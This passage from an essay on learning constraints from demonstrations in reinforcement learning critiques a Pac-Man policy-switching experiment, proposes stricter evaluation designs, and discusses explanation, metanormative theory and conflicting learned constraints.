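If switching has the benefit that Noothigattu and colleagues expect, the agent should score more points than π_C alone while still sparing the ghosts. But π_C already averages 1,268.52 of the 1,370 points available without eating a ghost, so a compliant switching agent can gain at most 101.48 points, or 8%. An average above 1,370 would mean that the agent was eating ghosts.

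The true limit is lower, because the ceiling assumes that a player clears the maze in 100 steps, and each further step takes a point off the score. If the fastest safe game takes 130 steps, switching can add at most about 71 points.

A gain that small is also hard to detect. Suppose an agent loses 5% of its games and each loss lowers its score by about 1,000 points. Its scores then have a standard deviation of about 218, and the difference between two agents' averages over 100 games has a standard error of about 31. An improvement of 20 points would be smaller than that error. A tester would need about 950 games per agent to make the improvement twice the standard error, while Noothigattu and colleagues tested each value of λ on 100.

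The experiment is good evidence that an orchestrator can learn when to hand over control and that λ changes how the agent behaves. It can't show that the combined agent is better than π_C, probably because the demonstrator played so well. A designer needs to know whether it is better before adding a second policy and the problems of switching. If weaker demonstrations had left π_C with an average of 700, a compliant agent could have gained up to 670 points, and 100 games would have been plenty to show the improvement.

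### A more telling test

In a better test, the tester would tell several people the rule of a game, record them playing, and give the learner only the recordings. The tester would then know the rule, as in the benchmark, but the demonstrations would contain real mistakes and uneven play. Some of the players should be poor at the game, since a reward policy should help most there. The tester can also hold out a few players' games and check whether the learned constraint forbids any of their moves. If it forbids moves that obeyed the rule, the learner has inferred a restriction that the rule doesn't contain.

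The agent should be tested on rules its designer did not anticipate. The Pac-Man test fell short of this because the learner started with a feature for ghosts eaten. In a stricter test, one team would fix the features before another team picked the rules, such as "don't eat a capsule while a ghost is still scared."

The demonstrations should use mazes where at least one rule the players know never matters. No learner could infer that rule from the demonstrations, so breaking it in a later maze isn't a failure of inference. The test is then whether the system reports that it has no evidence about the forbidden act or treats the act as permitted.

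The next test is to change the layout of the environment, as *ILCL* (2025) did. *ILCL* infers rules written in logic from demonstrations that follow constraints over time. After learning a constraint in one set of environments, it trained a new policy under that constraint in each of 10, 4 and 4 new environments for its three tasks. It counted a whole run as a violation if any step broke the true rule.

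Training a new policy in each layout tests whether the constraint transfers. For a switching agent, the tester also needs to freeze π_R, π_C and the orchestrator and then change the maze, because a delivery robot doesn't retrain when someone moves a fence. If the retrained agent obeys the rule and the frozen one doesn't, the constraint transferred but the policies or the orchestrator did not. A maze with a capsule right beside the ghosts' starting point would be a good choice because the orchestrator is likely to switch policies too late there.

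Finally, the tester should compare the switching agent with π_C alone, a single policy trained on the weighted sum of both rewards, and an agent with a hand-written rule. The tester should set λ on the training mazes and then keep it fixed, because choosing it based on test results would favor the switching agent.

### What the log of policies explains

For the Pac-Man agent, an observer can tell which policy is in control and why the orchestrator chose it, but neither explains the move.

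Suppose Pac-Man reaches a junction with a scared ghost four squares to the right, and turns left. The log shows that π_C was in control because a scared ghost was close, but not why π_C chose left. It may have turned left to avoid eating the ghost. But π_C also earns reward for eating dots and winning, and loses reward when a dangerous ghost catches it, so it may have turned left because there were more dots there.

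An engineer can check whether the rule explains a move by splitting π_C's value for each possible move into four parts, one for each term in its reward. If the agent turns left and turning right would have been 155 points worse on ghosts and 2 points worse on dots, the rule explains the turn. If both turns are equally good on ghosts and the left one is 9 points better on dots, the rule had nothing to do with it, even though the "constraint policy" made the move. Russell and Zimdars' agents keep separate values of this kind. The parts add up to π_C's value only if each is calculated on the assumption that π_C, with all four terms, makes the later moves.

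Even this breakdown explains a decision only in terms of the reward. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) draws on a distinction between explaining how a system reached a decision and justifying it, which means showing why the decision was a good one. The paper calls "it maximized the reward" an uninformative justification. "The ghost term was 155 points worse" explains the turn much better, but justifies it only if there is a good reason for the ghost term.

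### Whether the learned rule is a moral one

Metanormative theory is the part of philosophy that studies what standards such as morality, law and self-interest have in common. Knoks and Slavkovik apply it to reinforcement learning. They treat a reward function as a standard because it makes some policies better than others. The task reward represents the agent's own goals, so a policy that maximizes it is rational. To call a policy moral, a designer therefore needs a separate reward function that represents only morality.

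They argue that, by this test, nobody has a principled basis for calling the Pac-Man agent's behavior moral or immoral. The reward behind π_C mixes the penalty for eating ghosts with points for dots and for winning, so it represents neither morality nor the game.

Using the learned reward to measure obedience would partly measure skill. When the learned weights are put on the scale of the game's own scoring, an agent that eats all 97 dots, wins and spares every ghost scores about 315. An agent that eats 20 dots and then loses, also without eating a ghost, scores about −171. Both obeyed the rule perfectly, but their scores differ by about half the penalty for eating a ghost.

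Noothigattu and colleagues reasonably reply that they define sparing the ghosts as the desirable constraint "for the sake of demonstration", and that they expect real constraints to come from laws and business guidelines as well as ethics. They also judge the agent by the number of ghosts it eats, not by the learned reward.

Knoks and Slavkovik describe normative multi-agent systems, a field in which researchers stipulate that certain norms are moral and call behavior moral when it complies with them. They agree that this gives clear criteria, but they don't assume that setup. The Pac-Man test fits it well, and by that standard π_C's 0.03 ghosts per game is close to full compliance. The objection is stronger outside the laboratory, where nobody has written the rule down and the only standard available is the learned reward, which is a mixture.

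ICRL avoids the mixture because it holds the task reward fixed and learns a separate cost. This cost is the separate function that Knoks and Slavkovik ask for, but separation alone doesn't make it a moral function. Scobee and Sastry's method represents exceeding a speed limit and exceeding the limit of a car's engine in the same way, as behavior that never appears in the data.

A worse case arises when taxi drivers turn down well-paid trips to a poor neighborhood. ICRL would infer a ban on going there. The agent could pass all three tests, since its constraint matches the drivers' rule, its behavior obeys that rule and its earnings match theirs. The tests compare the agent with its demonstrators, so they can't show that the demonstrators were wrong.

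Knoks and Slavkovik point out that explaining why a fact counts as a moral reason takes a substantive moral theory, such as one about consequences or respect for dignity. The data doesn't contain the reason for an inferred constraint, so someone has to supply it. A designer can ask what harm each rule prevents and drop any rule for which nobody has an answer. This is hard if one cost function covers several rules, because a cost of 1 doesn't indicate which rule the agent broke. Learning a separate cost for each rule makes the review possible.

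Separate costs also address a second complaint by Knoks and Slavkovik, that a single moral reward can represent only one kind of moral reason. They prefer an approach by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that gives each value its own reward function and ranks the values, so that the agent satisfies the highest one first. But they object to a fixed ranking. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare.

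Hard constraints with no ranking can conflict. If a car has inferred bans on hitting cyclists and on crossing solid lines, and it can avoid a cyclist only by crossing a solid line, then no action satisfies both constraints. The demonstrations may never have included such a case, so the designer has to decide beforehand which ban takes priority.
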